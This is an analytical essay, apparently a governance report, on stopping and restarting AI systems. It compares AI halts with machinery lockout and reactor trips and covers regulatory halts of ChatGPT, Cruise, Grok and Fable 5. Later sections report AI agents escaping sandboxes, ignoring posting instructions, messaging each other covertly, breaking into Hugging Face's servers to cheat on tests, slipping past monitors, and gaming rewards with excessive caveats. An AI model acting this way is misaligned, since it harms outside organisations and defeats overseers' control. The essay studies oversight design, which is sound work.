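Having the same person stop and restart a machine works well for lockout because that worker is at the machine and in danger. The same arrangement had a drawback for the 737 MAX. The FAA, which grounded the aircraft and later cleared it to fly again, had also originally certified it, so it was reviewing its own mistakes. This made the outside experts and foreign regulators more valuable.

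A company that restarts its own AI system is in roughly the position of Salem's Operations Manager. It may know the system better than any outsider, and it loses money while the system is off. The NRC made the utility commit to restart criteria before the next trip, involve a second reviewer and keep a file that an inspector could read later. It didn't try to find managers who were indifferent to money. An AI company could take the same three steps without waiting for a law. The second reviewer would need the power to block a restart, and shouldn't have a bonus that depends on the system's uptime.

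The rules also require different amounts of evidence for different restarts. A worker can check a press in minutes, while the checks on a reactor depend on what happened. If an AI agent has broken into another company's computers, someone outside its developer probably needs to review the evidence before it restarts, much as the NRC must when a reactor exceeds a safety limit.

### Many people to stop, few to restart

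In most of these cases, more people can stop a system than can restart it. An escalator is the extreme case. Anyone present may press its stop button, without expertise or permission (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*).

One reason to let fewer people restart a machine than stop it is that a needless restart can do far more harm than a needless stop. Another is that restarting safely requires more knowledge. A worker who sees a hand in the press knows enough to stop it, but nobody should start it after seeing only one side. If ten people watch a system and any of them can stop it, it stops when the first one notices a danger. If any of them can also restart it, the least worried person can do so while the others still think it is dangerous.

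The argument is weaker where stopping is dangerous. Perez notes that a sudden stop can injure riders even on an escalator. Some chemical plants have to shut down in a particular order. An AI agent halted between two related changes can leave a customer's records inconsistent. In such cases it makes sense to let many people trigger a safe shutdown sequence but let fewer cut the power directly.

A more serious worry is that a costly restart makes people slow to stop. Suppose an engineer suspects that an agent is about to do $1 million of damage, and each hour of downtime costs $1,000. If the agent can be back in an hour, stopping it is worthwhile as soon as the chance of damage exceeds 0.1%. If every stop leads to a three-day review, it costs $72,000, and stopping is worthwhile only above 7.2%. An engineer who is 3% sure would stop the agent under the first arrangement and let it run under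 the second. (The figures are invented, and they assume that stopping always prevents the damage.)

There is some evidence that people delay stopping a system when restarting it is slow and expensive. When the Piper Alpha oil platform burned in the North Sea in 1988, killing 167 people, two neighbouring platforms went on pumping oil into the pipeline they shared with it. Lord Cullen's public inquiry criticised their managers for not stopping earlier. Accounts of the disaster often mention that production would have taken days to restart, at great expense, but also that a manager thought he needed permission from the shore to stop. The case therefore supports both parts of the usual advice on the asymmetry between stopping and restarting, which is that people should be able to stop without asking and should not have to dread the consequences.

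People can also be slow to stop a machine when restarting it would be no burden to them. In February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Perez, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button beside them, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. The riders didn't own the escalator and wouldn't have had to restart it.

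Salem's operators also hesitated because they neither understood nor trusted their alarms. On 25 February they had a valid signal that the reactor should trip, but they spent some 20 to 30 seconds checking the state of the plant. The NRC's response is probably the best answer to the worry about slow stops. It required the utility to change the operating procedures so that operators would trip the reactor at once whenever there was a positive sign that it should have tripped, without first evaluating the whole plant. The same reforms made restarting harder by requiring the formal review, so the inspection took place after the reactor was safely off instead of delaying the stop.

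None of these cases isolates the effect of an expensive restart. The effect seems likely enough to matter, but companies can reduce it without giving up the review. Salem's two routes help because most trips have a clear cause and can go to the Operations Manager. In the invented example, suppose nine reviews in ten take two hours and the tenth takes three days. The average stop then lasts nine hours and costs $9,000, and the engineer who is 3% sure once again has good reason to stop the agent.

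The company must also avoid penalizing the person who pressed the button. Alton Towers had tied bonuses to downtime targets, which gave people a reason to resent even a correct stop. An engineer on a night shift needs to know in advance that a mistaken halt won't count against them, and that the quick restart route is available if the cause turns out to be harmless.

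## AI services restarted with a government's permission

A company can arrange a quick way to restart after halts that its own staff order. If a public authority ordered the halt, the company has to satisfy that authority, which may not have said what would be enough. The authority's decision to lift the ban is the reset, and the company normally still has to switch the service back on. Since 2023, public authorities have halted a chatbot in Italy, driverless taxis in California, another chatbot in two Asian countries and, in June 2026, two of the most capable AI models then on the market.

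### ChatGPT in Italy

On 30 March 2023, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT can't answer users without processing what they type, so OpenAI switched it off in Italy. The Garante objected that OpenAI hadn't told people how it used their data and had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. It also objected that ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people and that OpenAI didn't check users' ages.

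Less than two weeks later, the Garante announced what OpenAI had to do by 30 April to have the order lifted. OpenAI had to explain how it used data and name a proper legal basis for doing so. It had to let people object to that use and have false information about themselves corrected, or deleted if correction wasn't technically feasible. It also had to ask users their age when the service reopened. Other tasks could wait until after the restart, with an information campaign due by 15 May and an age verification system by 30 September. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also divided the work at the Salem reactors into tasks required before restart and tasks that could wait until afterward.

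OpenAI reopened ChatGPT to everyone in Italy on 28 April. The company said it couldn't yet correct false information, so it offered to delete it instead, which the Garante's conditions allowed. The Garante welcomed the changes but kept its investigation open.

None of the conditions required OpenAI to train a new model, even though the Garante had objected to how the company trained the existing one. The Garante let the service resume before deciding whether that training was lawful. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million for several breaches, including training on personal data without an adequate legal basis. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and challenged it in a Rome court, which suspended it in March 2025 while the case continued.

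### Cruise in California

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi also hit her, then stopped. Its software then tried to pull over, as it would after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet. Machinery law doesn't cover taxis, but this restart would have failed that law's test for automatic restarts.

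California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It considered the cars unsafe for public roads and said the company had misrepresented safety information. According to the department, the video Cruise first showed its officials ended before the car started moving again. Cruise disputed this. The state's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, also suspended the permit it had issued, so Cruise needed approval from both agencies to carry passengers without a driver.

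The department set no end date. It told Cruise how to apply for reinstatement and said it would approve an application only once it was satisfied that the company had met the requirements. This left more to the officials' judgement than the Garante's list did, probably unavoidably, because the department no longer trusted what Cruise told it. Although a software update could show that a car would stay still after hitting someone, it could not show that the company would fully report its next accident.

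Two days after the suspension, Cruise also paused its driverless cars in other states. That pause was voluntary, so Cruise could end it without a permit from California. In 2024 it returned to some cities in stages, first with people driving the cars and then with the software driving under a person's supervision. A similar return was possible in California, where Cruise's permit for testing with a safety driver remained in force. But the driverless permits were still suspended when General Motors gave up the taxi business in December 2024.

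### Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

In January 2026, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. Malaysia's communications regulator restored access later that month, after the social network X, which offers Grok, said the required safeguards were in place. Indonesia's communications ministry restored access on 1 February, after X described its measures in a letter. The ministry called its decision conditional and said it could block Grok again if it found further violations.

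The two governments had blocked the connection to Grok, which kept running for users in other countries. Once they removed the block, people could use Grok again without any further action by xAI. Lifting the ban therefore also restarted the service, just as an engineer restarted the agent by restoring its credentials while its program was still trying to log in.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

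The American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June 2026. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the public version, Fable 5, had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners in its Project Glasswing, who use it to find and repair weaknesses in software.

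Researchers at Amazon then found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 identified software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026).

The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a source close to the company said that officials gave no details in the first call and asked only that Anthropic take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The source also said that Anthropic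 never refused to fix anything.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce. It required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. The requirement applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

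The halt therefore went further than the order required. Under the letter, Anthropic could have kept serving Americans, or restarted the models for them alone once it could check users' nationality, without needing a reset.

The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, who presumably included people the company needed to examine and repair the safeguards. They had to wait two weeks for an exemption. The American lockout standard, by contrast, allows for tests during a repair.

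### What Anthropic had to show

Officials gave several reasons for the halt, and each implied a different condition for ending it. Sacks wanted Anthropic to fix the bypass. An unnamed official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, which might take a few weeks. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries would use the models. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) also reports concern that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner with close links to China.

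Anthropic was told only that the restrictions would end once it had addressed the government's security concerns, according to people familiar with the talks cited in a Bloomberg report published in Fortune (2026). A better classifier could deal with the bypass, and a list of approved customers might ease the worry about partners. But if the weak point was the government's own computers, Anthropic could not fix it by changing the model.

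The Commerce Department has not published the letter, but Reuters had seen a copy by 15 June. A briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), names the two grounds given in the letter, although Perez describes the legal basis as unstated. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching certain foreign military intelligence services.

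It is unclear whether those grounds justified the order. People who use Fable 5 send requests to a server and never receive the model itself. In three opinions published between 2009 and 2014, the department had said that remote use of software is not an export, and Mayer Brown notes that Congress was still considering a bill to extend the controls to remote access. On 23 June, Legion, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued to have the order overturned, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

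Perez notes that the government also disclosed no specific finding about the danger. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order was based on a risk evaluation, not a phone call. He said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department, does such evaluations. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other departments had not reviewed the order and had not needed to.

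One department was therefore able to stop the models, judge the repair and lift the ban. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, the government was also reviewing its own earlier judgement. The Federal Aviation Administration did the same, more openly, with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Anthropic objected to both the decision and the process. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company says the bypass was narrow and revealed only minor vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It argues that applying this standard to every company would prevent almost all new model releases. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a process set out in law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical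 facts".

Some secrecy was justified, because more people would have learned the bypass from a published description. But that doesn't justify keeping the restart conditions secret too. The department could have required a safeguard that blocked the reported technique, and named who would test it, without explaining how the technique worked.

The private talks were quick. Fable 5 returned 19 days after the order, while ChatGPT had taken about four weeks to return to Italy. Semafor quoted a Commerce spokesman who presented the department's speed as a success. But customers abroad couldn't tell how close the models were to returning, and nobody outside the talks could check whether Anthropic had met the conditions.

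### How the two models came back

The models returned at different times, and the one with fewer safeguards came first.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases it to the public | Anthropic releases it to selected partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic switches it off for everyone | Anthropic switches it off for everyone |
| 26 June | It stays off, and the licence requirement remains | Commerce exempts more than 100 US institutions, and Anthropic starts restoring their access |
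| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement for everyone else |
| 1 July | Anthropic switches it on worldwide | US organisations have access, and many other partners are still waiting |

In a second letter, on 26 June, Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were now in place for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. He attached a list of the partners and exempted their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he reserved the right to change the list at any time.

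Starting with Mythos 5 made sense if the main worry was who would use the models. The government knew the institutions on the list, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that Anthropic had followed the same order when it first introduced this class of model.

Perez calls the restoration "sequenced and conditioned on evidence". The sequence is clear, but there is little sign that the first stage supplied evidence for the second. Only four days separated the stages, and neither side reported any results from the first. Those results would have been weak evidence about Fable 5 anyway, because Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and vetted defenders don't behave like the general public. The first stage did limit the harm the model could do.

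The published evidence about Fable 5 comes mainly from Anthropic. The company trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and Anthropic has promised to reduce these errors.

The 99% figure applies only to a technique that Anthropic already knew about when it trained the classifier. It is weak evidence of how well the classifier will block the next technique, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to such bypasses. Salem's new trip mechanisms only had to open a breaker, but a classifier has to recognise requests that people deliberately word to avoid detection.

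Anthropic also reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This supports the restart but makes the halt harder to justify, because the government had found the old safeguards inadequate. Anthropic's own tests raise a similar doubt about the halt, since every other model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit the vulnerability.

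The new classifier alone doesn't explain why the ban ended. It removed very little danger if Anthropic is right that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. If the government was instead right to see a serious threat from foreign intelligence services, one more classifier was weak evidence that the threat had passed. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* also reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

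Anthropic's promises probably played a large part in the government's decision to allow the restart. In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to the summary in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to some future models. Such promises may make later releases safer, but they are weak evidence that the model about to be restarted was safe.

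A shared measure of severity would have made it easier to set a condition for restarting in advance. Anthropic is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a bypass on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs and how easily people can find it. Its main intended use is deciding how urgently to respond, but an authority could also use it for restarts by stating the score below which it would let a halted service return.

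### Lifting the ban and switching the service on

The table compares the cases, with the two Anthropic models in separate rows.

| Service | Who stopped it | What the authority asked for | Who lifted the ban | Who switched the service on | Did it return in stages? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI, after the Garante's order | A published list of changes | The Garante | OpenAI | No, but some required work came later |
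| Cruise's driverless taxis in California | Cruise, after the state suspended its permits | Requirements met to the regulator's satisfaction | Nobody | Nobody | They did not return |
| Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia | The two governments, by blocking access | Safeguards and commitments from X | The two governments | Nobody, since it was still running | No |
| Fable 5 | Anthropic, after Commerce's order | No published conditions | Commerce | Anthropic | No |
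| Mythos 5 | Anthropic, after Commerce's order | No published conditions | Commerce, in two steps | Anthropic | Yes, by group of users |

Fable 5 shows the separation between permission and restart most clearly. The model stayed off when Commerce withdrew its controls on 30 June, and Anthropic switched it on the next day with the new classifier in place. Access to Claude through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services was to return separately. Nobody had to restart at a particular time, so Anthropic could have waited longer if the classifier had failed a last check.

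The Grok cases had no such interval. If X's safeguards had not been working in Indonesia, women shown in new images might have been the first to find out. A regulator that blocks a service from outside could create an interval by having the company switch the service off for that country before the block ends. The regulator could then lift the block and test the service from its own account, and the company would open it to the public only after the test.

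Access to Mythos 5 remained restricted after the ban ended. From 30 June no foreign partner needed a licence, but Anthropic had restored access only for a set of US organisations and was still coordinating with the government about the rest. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the same arrangement. Caution is reasonable with a model this good at hacking, but a partner in London still waiting in July had no order to challenge in court and couldn't easily tell whether the government or Anthropic was keeping it out.

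The government can also bring the ban back. Lutnick kept the right to require licences again if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments, according to the Reuters journalists Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Anthropic warns investors in the prospectus for its planned stock market listing that similar actions could occur in future (Reuters, *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships*, 2026). The company can try to keep its commitments, but it has no way of knowing which change of circumstances would be enough to halt the models again.

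## AI training and agents restarted by their own developers

Anthropic could not bring Fable 5 back for everyone until the Commerce Department lifted its order. In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic halted several other systems without an order from any authority. Each company then chose the conditions for restarting, judged whether it had met them and gave the start command. Most of the halted work was internal training and testing, so outsiders learned of it mainly from the companies' own publications, often weeks later.

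### A model that kept trying

OpenAI designed one of its models to work alone for very long periods and allowed limited internal use under monitoring. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model kept trying to get around obstacles where earlier models had stopped. In one test, it was told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace chat service. Instead, it got out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep its code away from everything else, and posted the results on a public website.

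OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It then trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks and built a monitor that reviews a whole session, since steps that look harmless individually can add up to something forbidden. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model had permission to end on its machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

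OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since. Those weeks of real use are probably better evidence than the replay, because OpenAI had built the safeguards from the same kinds of failure that it replayed. The model's behavior also varies between runs, so a replay in which nothing goes wrong may not have tested the safeguards. OpenAI didn't publish the dates of the pause and the return, or say who approved the return.

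When the monitor pauses a single session, the user looks at what the model was doing and can restart the session if the alarm was false. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a similar plan for customers of Astra, the much more capable model the company released in September. In ChatGPT and in Codex, the company's programming tool, the user may get a request to review the paused action. A task that a customer runs through other software just stops.

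The user knows what the task was for, but also wants it finished and may not understand the paused action. Letting the user decide whether to restart seems acceptable when a mistake would damage only the user's own files. But if the paused action was an attempt to enter somebody else's computer, the person it would harm has no say in the decision.

### Restarted before anyone knew the cause

The restart that did the most harm came in early July 2026. During May and June, agents in training had used an internal software service in ways OpenAI hadn't intended, to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. On 4 July their activity brought the service down. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the security team blocked a known weakness, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity evaluations, tests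 in which agents try to break into software.

According to the timeline in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the rebuilt service went online at 01:16 on 6 July. Three early attempts to reach the internet through it failed, but an agent succeeded just under 47 hours after the rebuild. From 11 July, agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for material that would help them cheat on the tests. OpenAI began stopping the evaluations on 19 July, after a security alert.

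Before the restart, the team had repaired a real fault and looked into how the agents took over the service, but it had not understood what they were using it for. In late May, another team had seen an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the July incident didn't know about the board. The staff at Salem had made a similar mistake when they restarted a reactor without noticing that its automatic trip had failed.

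### Clearing the work job by job

After discovering the attack, OpenAI paused the use of its most capable models in research jobs that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then reviewed each job separately to decide whether it could resume (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). Some jobs resumed under the new controls, while others needed changes first. Separate decisions take more work than one order to resume everything, but they let a low-risk job resume without waiting for a dangerous one.

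A second reason for caution emerged in early August, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra. Critical is the higher of two levels in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. Under *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model at this level needs safeguards during development as well as before release. On 18 August many Astra jobs were still waiting for computers that were better isolated. OpenAI moved its research on safety and alignment (making models behave as intended) first.

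OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In this kind of training, a model attempts practice tasks and receives rewards for good results. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its AI development over safety. OpenAI announced the pause on 18 August, although staff had mentioned slower testing earlier that month at a security conference, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

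The largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI planned to use smaller runs first to assess how the models behaved, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It published no threshold for how much evidence would be enough. It restarted the run on 28 August. Four days later it disclosed the restart and said the new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

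Two days before that restart, OpenAI had listed "approving restoration" among the decisions for which it still had to clarify responsibility. When it disclosed the restart, it did not say which person or body had approved the largest run. Management presumably did. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of safety leaders from across the company, makes recommendations to management, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees safety.

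METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the safety of AI models, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour on 26 August. OpenAI didn't make the two organisations' approval a condition of restarting.

### The September pause

In September OpenAI again halted work with its most capable models, after a research model had used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. NDTV dates the incident to 2 September. The Tribune quotes OpenAI's announcement that it resumed work on 1 October, "11 days" after the pause began, which puts the start of the pause on 20 September. The Press Trust of India, which reported on OpenAI's account at the time, also dated the incident to 20 September. NDTV's date may be a typing error that dropped the zero, since OpenAI would otherwise have waited 18 days to act.

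Less than three weeks before the incident, OpenAI had said its new requirements were in place. Either they applied to the model and failed to stop the configuration error, or they didn't cover it yet.

OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, the Associated Press reported. It attacked its own defences before restarting, as it had during the two-week pause. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of the research environments, and some reached the live internet through unknown flaws in outside software and mistakes in OpenAI's set-up. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses, barred internet access during the training of its most capable models and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems.

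An attack of this kind is a much better test than waiting to see whether anything happens, but OpenAI's reported result is narrow. In a statement quoted by The Tribune, the company says only that it found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting it. Agents may still have a difficult way to get online, or an easy one that the monitors would detect.

One of the flaws was in Brotli, a common tool for compressing data. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's source code had contained a fix for the underlying fault since February, but its developers hadn't released a new version. Anyone who checks a system before a restart should therefore look at the software it actually runs, because a fix can exist for months without reaching that software.

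OpenAI announced the restart on 23 October, 22 days after it happened. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organizations it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the patches. Their pilot review was separate from OpenAI's work before the October restart.

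### What Anthropic resumed and what it kept off

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic began reviewing records of its own evaluations. It reviewed 141,006 runs, according to Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress who had written to the company. On 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The earliest was in April and had gone unnoticed for about three months.

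According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company paused external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models and, briefly, internal ones. For several weeks it also paused the riskier reinforcement learning environments, which consist of practice tasks and the software in which a model attempts them. By 31 August most of the work had resumed.

| Halted work | Status on 31 August 2026 | What Anthropic required |
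| --- | --- | --- |
| Internal cybersecurity evaluations | Running | A monitor that blocks escape attempts before they run, and stronger isolation for high-risk tests |
| External cybersecurity evaluations | Running | Rules for testing partners on isolation, instructions and monitoring |
| Most reinforcement learning | Running | A similar monitor in the higher-risk environments |
| Some high-risk environments | Paused | A manual review |
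| Other high-risk environments | Paused | An updated version of the monitor |

Anthropic built the training monitor differently from the one for evaluations, to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

Under the rules, partners must verify before each start that the sandbox is configured correctly, and should confirm that the task can be solved in principle, because agents with an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. OpenAI's findings from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack support this. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board.

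Anthropic's August post also described two interventions from earlier in the year. In February the company noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was learning to exploit its rewards, for example by adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the practice tasks and continued from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned the behaviour. Developers can remove a fault from a model in training this way if somebody notices it and has kept an old enough checkpoint, but returning an agent to an earlier point in its task doesn't remove a fault in its model.

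In April Anthropic froze all changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks. Each flagged environment had to be fixed by its owner and given a new certification before it could enter another training run.

Anthropic later tested what happens without such checks by training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems, and it behaved worse than it had before this training. A company that repairs its sandbox but restarts training with the same faulty tasks may therefore teach the next model the behaviour that led to the halt. The simulations don't show how often this would happen in practice.

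### The restarts compared

| | OpenAI's long-running model | OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI in September | Anthropic after its July review |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The model got around restrictions | The attack, then concern about Astra | A research model reached the internet | Three cases of access to real systems |
| Scope | Internal use | Research jobs with code or internet tools, two weeks of reinforcement learning, and the largest run until 28 August | Training, evaluation and tool use of the most capable models | Cybersecurity evaluations and riskier training environments |
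| Stated condition for resuming | None published in advance | New security controls and, for the largest run, more evidence of alignment | Confidence in additional safeguards | New monitors, stronger isolation and rules for partners |
| Named decision-maker | None published | None published | None published | None published |
| Outside check | None published | An investigation of the incident, but no outside approval of the restart | None reported for the restart | A METR review, still only planned when work resumed |
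| Disclosure | Several weeks after the return | The two-week pause on 18 August, and the largest run's restart after four days | The pause within days, the restart after 22 days | 31 August, after most work had resumed |

### Thirty minutes to rule out a real alarm

OpenAI has published a fairly precise rule for stopping. It works in four steps:

1. Automated monitors watch a model's internal activity and pass suspicious cases to more thorough automated investigators, which examine its reasoning and actions.
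2. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the monitors have found something concerning.
3. If the case looks like a violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams at any hour.
4. If those teams can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The fourth step rightly requires a team to stop if it is still unsure after half an hour, even if nobody has shown that the danger is real. At Alton Towers, the engineers assumed that the control system was wrong and overrode it.

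Half an hour can still be too long, because on 11 July agents shared Hugging Face's credentials with one another 29 minutes after their first successful attack on the company's servers. The rule therefore depends on early warnings. OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the staff it pages don't respond.

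OpenAI has published no equivalent rule for restarting. If the teams pause a run and learn an hour later that the alarm was false, they can presumably let it continue, but OpenAI hasn't specified who decides this or what happens if nobody can explain the alarm. On 26 August OpenAI promised clearer rules on who can stop a run "or approve restarting it". OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't clearly settle these questions, because its risk process applies to released models and only in some cases to internal ones.

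The obvious counterpart would keep the same burden of proof, so a run would stay paused until someone showed that the alarm was false or dealt with its cause. That works only if people are careful about calling alarms false. Anthropic found that its reviewers had wrongly dismissed some warnings about training environments, which kept flawed environments in use for longer, and it is tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. At OpenAI, a researcher who knows that the run must stop at minute 30 may be tempted to call the alarm false just before then. Paging the safety and security teams as well should help, if any of the three teams can insist on the pause.

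### Safety cases before a run continues

In September 2026 OpenAI proposed requiring safety cases before frontier training runs continue. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already applied the idea to decisions about developing AI systems, including training them, and about releasing them.

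For a halted run, the main claim might be that two more weeks of training will not lead to agents entering other people's computers. The developer would break this into smaller claims and give evidence for each, so that a reader could attack the weakest one. An invented example might look like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | A reader's objection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents can't reach the internet | After the repairs, test agents tried to get out and failed | They may have missed a route |
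| The monitor would notice an attempt | It caught replays of past incidents | The next attempt may look different |
| Staff could stop the run in time | They timed a practice halt | It may take longer at night |
| The model rarely attempts it | It ignored tempting targets in tests | It may behave differently in real training |

OpenAI has published evidence of the kind in the last row. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went after forbidden targets in 56% of runs without its usual safeguards, while Astra did so in none. The difference is large, but the tests cover a type of misbehaviour that OpenAI already knew about. Anthropic says its pre-release checks had not detected the degree of misalignment seen in its incidents. It has since added tests for the behaviour, but still finds it hard to identify the most concerning behaviours reliably.

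In a training run, the evidence also goes out of date because the model keeps changing. During one of the runs that contributed to the model behind the Hugging Face attack, agents probed their surroundings more often as training progressed. A safety case from the first week would have described a better-behaved model than the one the run produced. The safety case should therefore name the checkpoint that the developer tested and limit how much further training it covers. The run should stop at that limit until someone has repeated the tests.

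Somebody also has to accept the safety case. If the developer's own management accepts it, the company is still approving its own decision to restart, although a board member or an inspector can later read the argument it relied on.

### Whether developers should authorise their own restarts

A developer's engineers know which jobs run untrusted code and which monitors cover them. That knowledge let OpenAI clear its research jobs one at a time. An outside reviewer would first have to learn the system, and might need access to trade secrets and to a model capable of serious hacking, which creates a security risk. A company that needed permission to restart might also hesitate to halt anything.

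The companies did hold back at some expense. OpenAI kept its largest run off beyond the two-week pause and described the cost of its security work as "great". It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Experts quoted by Forlini put the computing cost of investigating the attack alone at $4 million to $15 million. Anthropic threw away three days of training and still had some environments switched off at the end of August.

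These costs are also the main reason to doubt the arrangement, because the developer pays for every day of delay but bears only part of the damage from a bad restart. Suppose another week of checks would cost a developer $10 million and lower the chance of an attack by two percentage points. An attack would cost the developer $200 million and other people $1 billion. To the developer, the week is worth 0.02 × $200 million = $4 million, so it restarts. If it counted everyone's losses, the week would be worth 0.02 × $1.2 billion = $24 million, and it would wait. (The figures are invented, and a developer that expected to pay full compensation would reach the second answer by itself.)

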